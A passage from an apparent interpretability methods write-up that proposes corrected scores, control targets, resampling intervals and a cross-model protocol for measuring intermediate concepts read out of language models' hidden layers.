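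*Silent Dissent* only subtracts the control score, which also puts B ahead here. Subtraction and the corrected score can rank two cases differently when one has a high control score. With s = 0.60 and c = 0.40, the difference is 0.20 and the corrected score is 0.33. With s = 0.25 and c = 0.03, the difference is 0.22 and the corrected score is 0.23. Subtraction therefore ranks the second case higher, while the corrected score ranks the first higher. The choice probably matters little in *Silent Dissent* at k = 100, because the control's hit rate on Qwen3.5-4B's development data was only 0.02 to 0.05.

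The formula assumes that the control appears as often as the target would by chance. If the control is too closely related to the target, so that representing Mars also raises "Neptune", then c includes some of the effect being measured and the corrected score is too low. If the control is too remote or too rare, c is too small and the score is too high. Gong and colleagues' random baseline, which never exceeds 0.33 percent, is too low in this way. It shuffles the whole ranking at each layer, but real readouts favor words that suit the prompt. Their paired prompts offer a better control, since each prompt could be scored for its partner's concept.

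The corrected scores also need error bars. If A and B each had 200 items and all four shares were independent, the 95 percent interval for B's lead of 0.03 would run from about −0.07 to 0.14. Distinguishing a lead that small from zero would take about 2,100 items per model. Testing both models on the same items usually reduces this number, because some of the variation in item difficulty cancels.

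### A protocol for comparing models

The middle column of the table lists published practice. The right column and the division by 1 − c are proposals, and whether they make comparisons more reliable is still untested.

| Step | Closest published practice | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Same items | Gong and colleagues use the same 2,400 prompts in five models | Keep only items that pass the next step in every model |
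| Targets the model computes | *Silent Dissent* requires correct answers to each step and to the whole question | Check that swapping the concept changes the answer |
| Control targets | *Silent Dissent* draws a random entity of the same type | Match word frequency and the number of tokens that can count as a hit |
| Fixed layers | *Silent Dissent* and Gong and colleagues fix a range for each model in advance | Read the same number of layers in every model and average them |
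| Uncertainty | *Silent Dissent* resamples its records, and separately its entities | Give an interval for the difference between models |
| Next-token agreement | Gurnee and colleagues report it alongside concept recovery | Measure it on the same items and layers |

The first two steps conflict. The four models in *Silent Dissent* recalled between 3.2 and 9.2 percent of a pool of 45,595 facts. If recall were independent across models, we would expect fewer than one fact to be common to all four. Models tend to recall the same famous facts, so the real overlap is larger, but a test restricted to it provides little evidence about obscure facts. A sensible compromise is to report results on the shared facts as the main comparison and results on each model's full set separately.

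The swap test is needed because, as with the Eiffel Tower prompt, a model may know a fact and still skip the expected step. In one control in *Silent Dissent*, a coordinator told the agents what to say regardless of what they believed. The original entity's score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B. In the other three models, it was 0.48 to 0.79 when they answered alone and 0.04 or less in the control. Those low scores may mean only that the agents didn't need to work out the answer. The swap should use a representation derived without the lens under test, or a poor lens could remove the items it fails on.

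Control targets need as many chances to rank well as the real targets. *Silent Dissent* looks for the first token of each main word in a name and keeps the best rank, so a university with three main words in its name gets three chances and "Spain" gets one. Choosing a control with the same number of main words removes that advantage. Matching on word frequency is harder, because a word common in English web text may be rare in another model's training data. Matching on each word's average rank over unrelated prompts, measured separately for each model and lens, would be more direct.

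Resampling shows how much a score depends on the particular items tested. The researchers draw a new set of the same size from the original, with repeats allowed, recalculate the score, and repeat this a thousand times. For Qwen3.5-4B, resampling individual records gives a 95 percent interval of 0.78 to 0.92. But the records involve only 18 intermediate entities, and resampling entities instead of records gives a wider interval of 0.67 to 0.92. The wider interval is a better guide to how well the lens would work on new entities.

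Next-token agreement is worth reporting because it helps explain differences in plausibility. If a model's corrected score falls in its last layers while agreement rises, its readouts are probably shifting toward the model's next-token prediction. If both are low, the lens may be using the wrong coordinates, or the state may hold something that no single token expresses.
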